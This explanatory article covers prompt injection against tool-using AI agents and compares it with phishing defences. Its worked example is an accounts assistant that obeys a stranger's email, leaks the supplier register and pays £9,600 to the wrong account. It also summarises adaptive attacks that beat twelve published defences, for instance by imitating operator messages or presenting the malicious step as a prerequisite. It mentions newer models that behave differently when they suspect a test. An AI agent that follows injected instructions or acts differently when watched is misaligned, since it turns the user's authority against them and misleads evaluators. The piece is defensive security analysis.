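# Building security rules into software agents, and the attacks that remain

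## How an agent can be controlled by the text it reads

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, send a message, change a file or pay a bill. A language model is a program that continues text one small piece, or token, at a time. Developers are quickly connecting these models to outside systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions rather than look up information.

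The main security problem for these agents is prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Developers can train the model to ignore such text, or they can use ordinary code outside the model to restrict what the agent does, whatever it has read. To judge either approach, readers need some understanding of how a sentence in an email can cause an agent to make a bank transfer.

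### The agent loop

One example is an accounts assistant at a company that buys from a few dozen suppliers. It takes typed requests from a clerk and has four tools. `read_mail` returns messages from the accounts inbox. `look_up_supplier` returns a supplier's contact address and bank account from the company's register. `send_mail` takes a recipient, a subject and a body. `pay_invoice` takes an invoice number, an amount and a bank account, and makes the payment. The clerk and the company that set the assistant up are insiders, and what they write counts as trusted data. Anyone else who can get a message into the inbox is an outsider, and what they write is untrusted. Outsiders include suppliers, a thief who has broken into a supplier's mailbox, and any stranger who knows the address.

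An agent gets from the clerk's request to a payment through a loop. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this loop for the company's Claude models, and agents from other developers work in much the same way.

1. The surrounding program sends the model the clerk's request, together with a description of each tool and the arguments it takes.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and fills in its arguments.
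3. The program runs the function. The model never runs anything itself.
4. The program adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The model produces its next call or its answer, and the loop continues until there is an answer.

Text takes effect at step 3, where ordinary code already runs, so a defender can add a check there. Outsiders can influence the model through step 4, which adds the body of every email the assistant opens to the text the model uses to choose its next call.

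### Instructions and data in one stream

The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens. Developers label each passage in the sequence with a role tag, which records whether it comes from the operator, the user, the model or a tool. They also train the model to give each role a different level of authority, and to treat a tool's output as information, never as instructions.

The tags are a weak boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models judge who is speaking largely by how a passage sounds, so an email that sounds like a trusted source can gain some of that source's authority. They trained a classifier on models' internal activations, using identical web text inside different tags so that the classifier could learn only the tag's effect. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening with the open model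 gpt-oss-20b. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning, and 83% with all tags removed. When the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, the same passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. One conversation is thin evidence, but the researchers saw the same pattern in other models, and role confusion correlated with the success of attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier detected the least confusion to 70% where it detected the most.

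Security engineers have seen this mixing of data with instructions before, most famously in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a web page asks for a supplier's name and pastes whatever the visitor types between two quotation marks in a query. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by more SQL ends the name early, and the database runs the rest as a command. Parameterised queries solved this problem. The program sends the query with a placeholder for the name, and the database parses it and fixes its structure. The program supplies the visitor's text only after that, so the database can treat it only as a name.

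This works because SQL has a grammar that a parser can use to separate commands from values. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups SQL injection with buffer overflows and malicious scripts in web pages, and observes that engineers defeated each of them by imposing structure, not by getting better at recognising hostile input. Natural language has no such grammar. "Please pay the balance to the account below" is a command when the clerk types it and information when a supplier does, and the words alone don't show which it is. A placeholder whose contents were hidden from the model would restore the separation, but then the model could not read the invoice.

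In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way SQL injection can be, because a model only ever predicts the next token. This argument applies to the present type of model and is not a proof. Training lowers the rate at which models obey injected text but does not yet guarantee that they will ignore it.

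Prompt injection is direct when the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the conversation. It is indirect when the instructions are in content that the agent reads while working. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) does not separate the two kinds. This choice has some support, because a user who copies text from an attacker's web page into the request box brings in an outsider's words through the trusted channel, which fits neither definition neatly. The indirect kind is still the main worry for the accounts assistant, because the clerk can already have invoices paid without tricking it.

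### One email, with no defence

A clerk asks the agent to pay the invoices that came in this week. The inbox holds two. One is a genuine bill for £1,840 from a supplier, Harlow Paper. The other comes from a stranger and looks like a bill, but below the total the stranger has added what reads like an internal note. It tells accounts staff to first send the supplier register to an auditor at an outside address, then pay an overdue balance of £9,600 into a new bank account.

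The model calls `read_mail`, and the program returns both messages, so the stranger's note is now in the same sequence as the clerk's request. The model looks up Harlow Paper and correctly pays it. Then it looks up the other suppliers, calls `send_mail` to send their details to the outside address, and calls `pay_invoice` with £9,600 and the stranger's account. The program runs every call because each one names a real tool and has well-formed arguments. The mail server accepts the message, which comes from the company's own account, and the bank receives a valid credential. The clerk sees a sentence on the screen saying that this week's invoices are paid.

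How often a model follows such a note depends on the model and the wording. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) tested two small open models in 156 attack episodes each. One proposed the attacker's call in 64% of episodes and the other in 84%. Stronger models resist plain injections much better. When Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary fake command in a web page, most of the models they tried followed it in 0 to 2% of attempts, and gpt-oss-20b did in 26%. But an outsider can send many emails, and if each had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is 87%.

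The stranger can also commit a cruder fraud without injecting a command, by sending a plausible invoice in Harlow Paper's name with the wrong account number. An assistant that takes the number from the email will pay into that account. Some controls that block injected commands don't prevent this, because the email contains false information rather than orders.

### The confused deputy

The assistant in this story had real authority and used it for somebody else. The classic account of that failure, Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, is older than language models. It describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory,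 and the operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had permission to write there. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own and the user's, and had no way to specify which one it was using for each file.

Writers on agents use the term in a broad and a narrow sense. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses it broadly, for cases in which injected content manipulates an agent into using its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses it only for an agent that has a permission which the person commanding it lacks, such as an office assistant that shows an employee everyone's salaries because it can open the personnel database and the employee cannot. The distinction affects which remedy works. Running the agent with the user's own permissions prevents the salary leak but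 does not protect the accounts assistant, because the clerk is entitled to pay invoices and the stranger uses that entitlement.

Hardy's colleagues first patched their system with a command that let a program state whose authority it was using. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and grant the right to write to it. With these, a user could pass the compiler only files that the user was already allowed to write to. Both repairs depend on the two uses of authority being in different lines of code, where a programmer can tell them apart. A language model has no separate lines of code for acting for the clerk and acting on the email, which is why David C describes models as inherently confusable deputies whose risk can be reduced but not removed.

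### What the older security literature supplies

The Friday email did two kinds of damage. The payment violated integrity, meaning that someone changed the state of the company's affairs without the right to do so, and the leak of the register violated confidentiality, meaning that someone learned something they had no right to know. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by Saltzer and Schroeder, lists both along with denial of use, which here would be an email that causes the assistant to stop paying anybody. A control can prevent one of these violations without preventing another. For example, a rule that restricts payments to accounts on the register would have prevented the £9,600 payment but not the leak.

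Saltzer and Schroeder also state that every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires, which is known as the principle of least privilege. An assistant that summarises the inbox needs only the `read_mail` tool. David C reports a stricter version for agents, from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that processes a party's information drops to that party's privileges. Applied strictly, this rule is safe but makes the accounts assistant nearly useless, because the assistant is not allowed to pay anyone once it has opened a stranger's invoice. Most designs for protecting agents are attempts at a compromise between this rule and the undefended loop.

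Enforcing any such limit requires a check between the request and the action. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, introduced the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough to analyze and test completely. He gave the example of a commercial machine of the day that could not meet all three requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but the operating system ran with that check suspended. If the operating system was counted as part of the monitor, the monitor became far too large to verify, because the operating system had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

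The natural place for a reference monitor in the agent loop is step 3, between the tool call and the code that runs it. Some agent designs would still violate Anderson's requirements. If the assistant has a tool that can edit the file holding the payment rules, the monitor is open to tampering. If the assistant can also reach the mail server from a general command line, some messages will leave unchecked. And if the monitor is a language model that evaluates each call, no one can analyse it in the way Anderson meant, and the injected text might persuade the second model too.

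The monitor needs a policy, a written set of rules specifying which tool calls are allowed and with which arguments. Surapani and colleagues argue that a sound decision must consider both who delegated authority to whom and where the content behind the request came from. Both matter for an inbox, which needs protection and is also a source of hostile text. Tracking where content came from requires labeling data, which has its own difficulties.

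### What a deterministic control promises

A control is deterministic when ordinary code outside the model enforces it and the same input always gets the same verdict, whatever the text has persuaded the model of. Aljumaily and colleagues classify lists of permitted tools, checks on arguments, and permissions tied to the current task as deterministic, but not warnings in the prompt, a second model that looks for injections, or human approvers. Deterministic controls are attractive because persuasive text doesn't affect them. A well-written email may talk a model into requesting a transfer to a stranger, but code that compares the account number with the register will still reject the transfer if the number isn't listed.

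But code enforces a bad rule as reliably as a good one. A limit of £10,000 per invoice would have let the stranger's £9,600 through every time. Programmers can also make mistakes when they write a rule in code. Suppose the company allows mail only to addresses ending in "harlowpaper.example", and the code checks only those final characters. It would then also allow mail to an attacker who registers "notharlowpaper.example". Aljumaily and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes by running 33 working attack variants against four deterministic monitors. A simple list of permitted tools let through 27 variants, naively written argument checks 18, more careful checks 6, and permissions bound to the task 1. They used their own test environment, so the exact counts will not carry over to other systems, but the spread shows that deterministic monitors can differ widely in how many attacks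 they stop.

Hardy's operating system was also deterministic, and the billing file was lost even though the system applied its permission rule exactly. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly warned that concentrating on mechanisms "logically impossible to defeat" may produce false confidence in the system as a whole.

### Measuring attacks and usefulness

Most research on these defences reports results on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test suite built around simulated office, banking, travel and chat systems. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each pairing a user task with an attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900 pairings. In the banking suite, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while an attacker injects text instructing it to send the attacker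 as much money as possible. Code then checks the simulated accounts to see what happened, because a language model acting as judge could be misled by the same injection. Attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack.

The two figures need to be read together, because an agent that refuses every request scores zero on both. Even an undefended agent can look safe on some tasks. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small open model with no protection on a sample of the suite, and attacks succeeded in 58% of chat cases, 19% of banking cases and none of the office cases. In a typical office task they inspected, the injected text reached the model, but the model ignored it and answered the user's question. That task required only reading and summarising, whereas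 the chat and banking tasks already had the agent posting messages and sending money, so it could carry out the attacker's action alongside the user's.

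## How far a model can be trained to ignore injected instructions

The most direct defence against the stranger's email would be a model that reads it and still pays the right invoices. Developers work towards this by changing the prompt, changing the model's training, and adding a second model that looks for attacks. A company can get much of the benefit by switching to a newer model, without writing any rules about payments or recipients.

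### Marking text and training the model

The simplest defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses special delimiters to separate trusted text from the rest and tells the model to pay most attention to the trusted part. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, so that the request is the last thing the model reads before it acts. Both are designed on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from its task.

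Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the operator above the user and the user above anything a tool returns. The training uses conversations in which passages of different rank conflict, and rewards the model for following the higher-ranked one. The weak point is the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, in which ready-made attacks that nobody had adapted to the hierarchy scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, where 1 is complete success.

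Developers can also fine-tune a model, or train it further, on examples of injections. Each example combines a task with data that contains a planted command. The correct output completes the task and ignores the command. For the accounts assistant, the examples might be thousands of invoices with false internal notes below the total. StruQ and Meta SecAlign are two published defences that work this way.

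### Detectors and hidden checks

A detector is a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, either before the agent reads it or after the agent writes it. Many detectors are small language models fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. A company can add one without altering the agent, but must choose how strict to make it. Honest supplier emails contain many commands, such as "pay by Friday" and "please update your records", so a strict setting will block real invoices.

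Other detectors rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel gives a model the incoming text along with an instruction to repeat a secret key and ignore everything else. If the model fails to repeat the key, Data Sentinel flags the text, because it has probably changed what the model is doing.

MELON runs the agent twice, the first time normally. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned in the first. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it probably came from the tools' output and not from the user. In the accounts example, only the normal run should try to pay Harlow Paper, but both might try to send £9,600 to the stranger.

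### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

The developers of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested against fixed lists of known attacks or automated attacks not adjusted to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

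In all of their attacks, the attacker proposes some hostile text, tries it, scores the result, and uses the score to write something better. Gradient attacks use the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes of wording would push it towards the attacker's goal, so they need full access to the model. Reinforcement learning attacks train another language model to write injections and reward it when the injections work. Search attacks keep a pool of candidate texts and have a language model rewrite the most promising ones. For the fourth kind, human attacks, the team ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

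The table gives the best automated result against each defence.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks trusted text | search | above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | repeats the user's request | search | above 95% |
| RPO | adds a computer-optimised prompt | reinforcement learning | 98% |
| StruQ | fine-tuning | reinforcement learning | every case tested |
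| Meta SecAlign | fine-tuning | search | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | fine-tuning | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | detectors | search | above 90% each |
| PIGuard | detector | search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | secret key | reinforcement learning | every case tested |
| MELON | second run with a different request | search | 95% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model. The other ten defences target injection. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, and as little as 1% of the time against the two prompt-based injection defences.

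Successful attacks often lacked the feature the defence was designed to counter. One attack on prompt sandwiching presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. Repeating the task does not help, because the malicious action appears to be part of it. Attacks on the fine-tuned models mostly imitated messages from the system's operator. Text that got past the detectors often read like a dull office policy, and a detector strict enough to catch it would also have blocked a lot of harmless text.

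On a subset of scenarios that the researchers tried both ways, human participants, taken together, succeeded in 100%, compared with 69% for automated search. This compares a group of people with a single program, so it does not show that the average person is the stronger attacker. But a defence can pass an automated test and still have holes that people will find.

These attackers had advantages that a stranger emailing an accounts inbox would normally lack. The search attack on the detectors, for example, received the detector's confidence score after each try. But the stranger could rent the same model, install the same detector and practise on a copy. Keeping MELON secret also gave limited protection. The search attack still succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of MELON, because it chanced on texts that triggered the malicious call only in the normal run.

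Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences, so the table can't be used to rank them. It also doesn't prove that training can't work. In earlier research on image classifiers, training against a fixed set of attacks also failed, but training against attacks that a program kept regenerating to beat the current model made classifiers robust to the types of attack it generated, though not to others. The defences in the table were added to models from 2025 and earlier, and developers have since put much more effort into the models themselves.

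### What repeated attempts do

The security firm Gray Swan tested prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. The attacks' success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates as high as 92%.

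If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^*k*. That gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The ten-attempt result is fairly close to the first figure, but the hundred-attempt result is far below the second.

The most likely reason is that some cases are much harder to break than others. Repeated attempts quickly break the weak cases, so later attempts are mostly on the strong ones. The figures fit a simple version of this idea well, in which the attacks in the test can never break 37% of cases, and each attempt on one of the remaining 63% has a 7.5% chance of succeeding.

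| Attempts | Measured | Same chance in every case | 37% of cases never yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

Three measurements can't establish that this explanation is right. The attempts may also have been similar, so that a model that resisted one was likely to resist the next. Still, the fit is a reason to think the probability of failure may level off rather than climb towards certainty as Narisetty and colleagues describe.

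If the split is roughly right, a persistent attacker will almost certainly break into some deployments and almost never into others, and the company running the accounts assistant doesn't know which kind it has. The 63% average doesn't describe either kind, and the single-attempt rate of 4.7% is even less useful to a company whose inbox accepts mail from anyone.

### Where the newest models stand

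Results since then depend heavily on how the agent perceives its environment. VentureBeat reported two results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document in which Anthropic published its tests of the model in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

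Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against it in 129 web browsing scenarios. On a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.5's rate was 33.6% after ten attempts, but it may have faced a different set of attacks, so the drop is only a rough indication of progress.

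Anthropic's models have since improved a little further. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and its twin Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, called Mythos 5.1 Anthropic's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reported that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the document, but warned that it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

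Smaller models are catching up too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matches Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a separate Gray Swan test, it was weaker than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, mostly when it operated graphical interfaces. An accounts assistant running on Haiku 5.5 is therefore more likely to resist injected instructions if it reads email through a plain mail tool than if it operates a webmail page.

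All of these results are for Claude models, so a buyer should not assume that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 would do equally well. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that is more careful when it suspects a test could have a lower attack success rate in tests than in real use.

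A score of zero also has a margin of error. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, seeing no successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers don't choose their attempts at random, so that limit may not hold in practice.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Willison describes the field trial closest to the accounts assistant. Fernando Irarrázaval set up an email assistant that ran on Opus 4.6 and held a secret, and invited the public to extract the secret by sending messages. He instructed the model in its prompt never to reveal credentials, run commands, send data out or change its own files because of something in an email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed.

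This was the same model that attackers broke 78.6% of the time through a graphical interface. The two results are compatible because the tests had different attackers, different goals and different ways of giving the model the text. Willison takes the failed attempts as evidence that training has made injection much harder. He still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, since someone with a more sophisticated method might succeed. For the accounts assistant, a bank transfer to a thief is usually irreversible.

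Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, in its auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether each action may go ahead. The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Willison wrote about the test on 8 August 2026.

Before the end of that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. He got the agent to download an archive and run code that looked harmless but loaded a hostile file from the archive. Willison noted, after a reader's comment, that this isn't a classic prompt injection because the model never obeys a malicious instruction from the website. Training a model to ignore injected commands therefore does not protect it against this kind of attack.

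### Whether the problem can be solved in the model

OpenAI, quoted by Narisetty and colleagues, holds that injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". People at Anthropic have sounded more confident. Willison quotes Boris Cherny calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", and Cat Wu saying of Claude Code's auto mode that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack".

These statements are compatible. Wu was talking about known attacks on one product, which has a classifier as well as a trained model, and she compared its risks with those of an average human reviewer. OpenAI was talking about eliminating the problem altogether. Attack success rates can keep falling for years without anyone being able to show that they have reached zero, because a test that finds no successful attack doesn't prove that none exists. Nasr and colleagues likewise say that surviving their attacks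 doesn't prove a defence is robust.

An attack success rate of 1 in 1,000 may be acceptable if the assistant drafts replies for the clerk to read. It is too high if the assistant can pay any account number it finds in an email, because the attacker can keep trying.

### Why use these defences anyway

Most attackers copy a trick that worked for somebody else and send it widely, rather than running an optimisation loop, and a well-trained model ignores most of these attempts. At the rates Ye and colleagues measured for plain fake commands, 200 such emails to the accounts inbox in a year would result in about 52 successful attacks on gpt-oss-20b and at most 4 on most of the other models. Anti-phishing training for staff similarly aims to lower the rate at which people fall for ordinary attempts.

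These defences are also cheap for the company that uses them. Delimiters and a repeated request cost a few extra tokens, and the model's developer has already paid for its training. Detectors are easy to add, and Nasr and colleagues still consider them useful against unsophisticated attacks, although their own attacks also got past several detectors used together. The main drawback in use is that detectors block some legitimate mail. Models fine-tuned with StruQ or with SecAlign, an earlier method related to Meta SecAlign, also did their ordinary tasks less well under attack.

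The best reason to keep trained defences is that some harm involves no forbidden action. Suppose the stranger's email persuades the assistant to tell the clerk that Harlow Paper has gone out of business and that its invoice can be ignored. The assistant has only answered a question, so there is no tool call for a rule to check. Or suppose the assistant writes to Harlow Paper at its registered address and wrongly accuses it of fraud. A check on tools and recipients would pass that email, because the recipient is on the list and the message is well formed. Only a person or a model that understands the message could recognise that something was wrong.

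## How built-in rules compare with training people against phishing

Phishing messages trick the recipient into giving away a password, opening a harmful file or paying a thief. Companies trained people to resist them long before they had software agents, and most large employers still do, often because a regulator or an insurer expects it. Some also enforce rules in code, such as a login that works only on the genuine site. Large trials of the training are relevant to the accounts assistant too, because the clerk who works with it reads the same inbox.

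### The trial at UC San Diego Health

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) followed 19,789 employees of a large American healthcare organisation through eight months of simulated phishing in 2023. Each employee received one fake email a month, from a set of ten, and failed if they clicked the link in it. The organisation randomly assigned staff to five groups of about 3,950. In the control group, a click led to an ordinary error page. In the other four, it led to a lesson, either a static page of advice or an interactive exercise with questions. Each kind of lesson came in a generic version and a version about the email the person had just clicked. Giving the lesson straight after the mistake is called embedded training.

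On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. This difference was statistically significant but much smaller than the differences between emails. Of the people who received a fake password reset, 1.8% fell for it, compared with 30.8% for a fake notice about vacation policy. Training made almost no difference with the vacation email, which 31.0% of the control group and 30% to 32% of the trained groups clicked. The largest relative improvement was on a warning about a login account, which few people fell for even without training. The failure rate for that email was 3.4% in the control group and about 1.1% in the trained groups.

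The share of people who had failed at least once rose steadily, from 9.7% in the first month to 56% by the eighth. Hundreds of employees avoided seven emails and clicked on the last one. The general security course that all staff had to take each year didn't seem to help either. People who had finished it within the past month failed about as often as those who were overdue to repeat it.

One reason for the weak results is that few staff read the lessons. They closed more than half of the training pages within ten seconds and completed only 24% of them. People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later than people who opened one without finishing. This may be a selection effect, since people who finish an optional lesson are probably more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues suspect that some of the benefit is real, because completing a static lesson brought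 no such improvement. But staff finished only 16% of the generic interactive lessons, compared with 33% of the generic static ones, so those who finished an interactive lesson may have been unusually careful.

The trial covered one organisation and counted clicks, which are less serious than typing in a password. The control group also took the annual course, so the 1.7 points measure only what embedded training adds to that course.

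### Why other studies disagree

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, found that embedded training made employees more susceptible to phishing. They sent eight simulated emails to more than 14,000 employees of a large company over 15 months, and showed a training page to half of those who fell for one. The training group went on to perform 2,730 dangerous actions, such as submitting a password, compared with 2,155 in the control group. The page may have reassured employees. In a questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered it said it had made them feel safe, and 40% took it as a sign that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Reading the page was voluntary, so the study didn't test compulsory training.

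In a later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of a training lesson from that of the reminder that comes with it. They sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. After a failure, some employees saw a training page, others got an email warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training, and a control group received no follow-up. Among people who failed at least once, 7.9% of the control group submitted their details all three times, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the training page and 1.5% of those who got the warning. These percentages represent about ten people, one person and two people, so the exact ratios mean little. Still, the warning worked about as well as the training page even though it contained no lesson, which suggests that the benefit comes from reminding people that phishing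 exists.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, trained staff before testing them, so everyone in the trained groups received the lesson. Among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm, the click rate was 10.6% after a lecture, 10.4% after a lecture with exercises and 9.8% with no training. None of these differences was significant. Harder emails raised the click rate from 7.0% to 15.0%. Some evidence suggested that training helped against the hardest emails, but the control group had only 462 people.

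Earlier research was more encouraging. *School of Phish*, a 2009 study of 515 people, found that 28 days after embedded training, they still retained what it had taught them. Slides from Carnegie Mellon's CyLab Usable Privacy and Security Laboratory describe a field study at a Portuguese internet provider in which the improvement lasted at least a week. Both results could also mean that the training acts as a reminder whose effect wears off over a few weeks.

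The largest study with results favourable to training is by Gordon, Wright and colleagues (2019), *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions*. They analysed almost three million simulated emails from six institutions and found that the odds of a click were about two-thirds lower once an institution had run more than ten campaigns. They had no untrained control group and didn't adjust for how convincing each email was. In San Diego, the choice of email mattered far more than training did, so a gradual shift to easier emails could explain much of such a decline. The same doubt applies to Tóth's *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), which reports that continuous training at 20 organisations halved successful compromises within six months. A fall over time is hard to interpret unless an untrained group receives the same emails.

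*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined records of 19,341 university employees over 17 simulated phishing campaigns. Of those who clicked on one simulated email, 20.0% clicked on the next, compared with 9.3% of those who hadn't. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people, but clicking and then seeing the lesson that followed still raised the chance of another click by somewhere between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. If some employees are persistently easier to fool, a company will protect them better by limiting the damage a mistake can do than by sending them another lesson, which is how many security teams respond to repeat clickers.

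### What a two-point improvement is worth

Suppose a thief sends a phishing email to 20 people in an accounts department, each of whom has an independent 10% chance of falling for it. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If training cuts each person's rate to 8%, the chance becomes 1 − 0.92^20, or 81%. For the chance to fall to 10%, each person's rate would have to fall to about 0.5%, far below anything training achieved in the trials.

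Training looks better when the damage grows with the number of victims. The expected number of people who fall for the email drops from 2.0 to 1.6, which leaves a fifth fewer accounts to clean up. But a thief often needs only one stolen password to get into the company's systems, and may want only one false payment.

### Logins that check the address

A passkey is a pair of linked cryptographic keys that replaces a password. When a clerk registers one with the company's bank at bank.example, the clerk's phone or computer creates the pair for that web address, keeps the private key and sends the bank the public key. A hardware key is a small device that holds the private key and works the same way. Each login follows these steps.

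1. The bank sends the browser a fresh random number.
2. The browser reads the address of the page and lets the device use only a key that belongs to that address.
3. The clerk approves the login with a fingerprint, a PIN or a touch.
4. The device uses the private key to sign a message that covers the random number and the address of the page.
5. The bank checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the number and the address are correct.

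Suppose a phishing email leads the clerk to a perfect copy of the bank's page at bank-secure.example. The browser finds no key for that address, so the clerk has nothing to give away. The thief could forward the real bank's random number to the fake page, but the browser would still look for a key under the fake page's address. A six-digit code from a text message doesn't protect against this, because the clerk can type it into the fake page and the thief can pass it to the real bank within seconds.

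This is a deterministic control, so it makes no difference how convincing the page looks or how tired the clerk is.

Ho and colleagues suggest that money would probably do more good if spent on hardware-based login, or on password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site, than on training. A news article from the university, UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, uses the broader term two-factor authentication. A company following that advice could choose text-message codes, which a fake page can collect. Password managers don't fully prevent phishing either, since a determined clerk can copy the password into a fake page by hand.

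Companies that adopted hardware keys have reported encouraging results. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring the keys in early 2017. In 2022 thieves sent employees of the internet company Cloudflare text messages that led to a fake login page. Three employees typed in their passwords, but the thieves couldn't log in without the hardware keys. Rozema and Davis cite a count of 9,931 accounts compromised at more than 130 organisations in the same wave of attacks. Google and Cloudflare were describing their own defences and had no control groups, but at Cloudflare the login check worked even after employees had been deceived.

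### What still gets past a secure login

After a login, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in. Malicious software on the clerk's computer can copy the cookie, and the thief can use the account without logging in. Sites can reduce this risk by making sessions short or tying them to one device.

Attackers can also get in through account recovery. People lose phones and hardware keys, so every service needs a way to let them back in. If the bank lets a customer who has lost a passkey reset the account through an emailed link, a thief who controls the mailbox can use that link to take over the account without the passkey.

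In many companies, employees recover their accounts through a help desk, which a thief can also phone. The thief claims to be an employee with a broken phone and asks the desk to register a new one. Attackers reportedly used a call of this kind to get into the casino company MGM Resorts in 2023, in an attack that Rozema and Davis say cost it an estimated $100 million. The login code would have correctly accepted the thief's new phone, because someone with the authority to register it had done so. A company can prevent this by requiring the employee to appear in person or to answer a call from the help desk to a number already on file, but this delays employees who really have lost a phone.

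A secure login also does nothing about a genuine clerk who logs in to the genuine bank and pays a false invoice.

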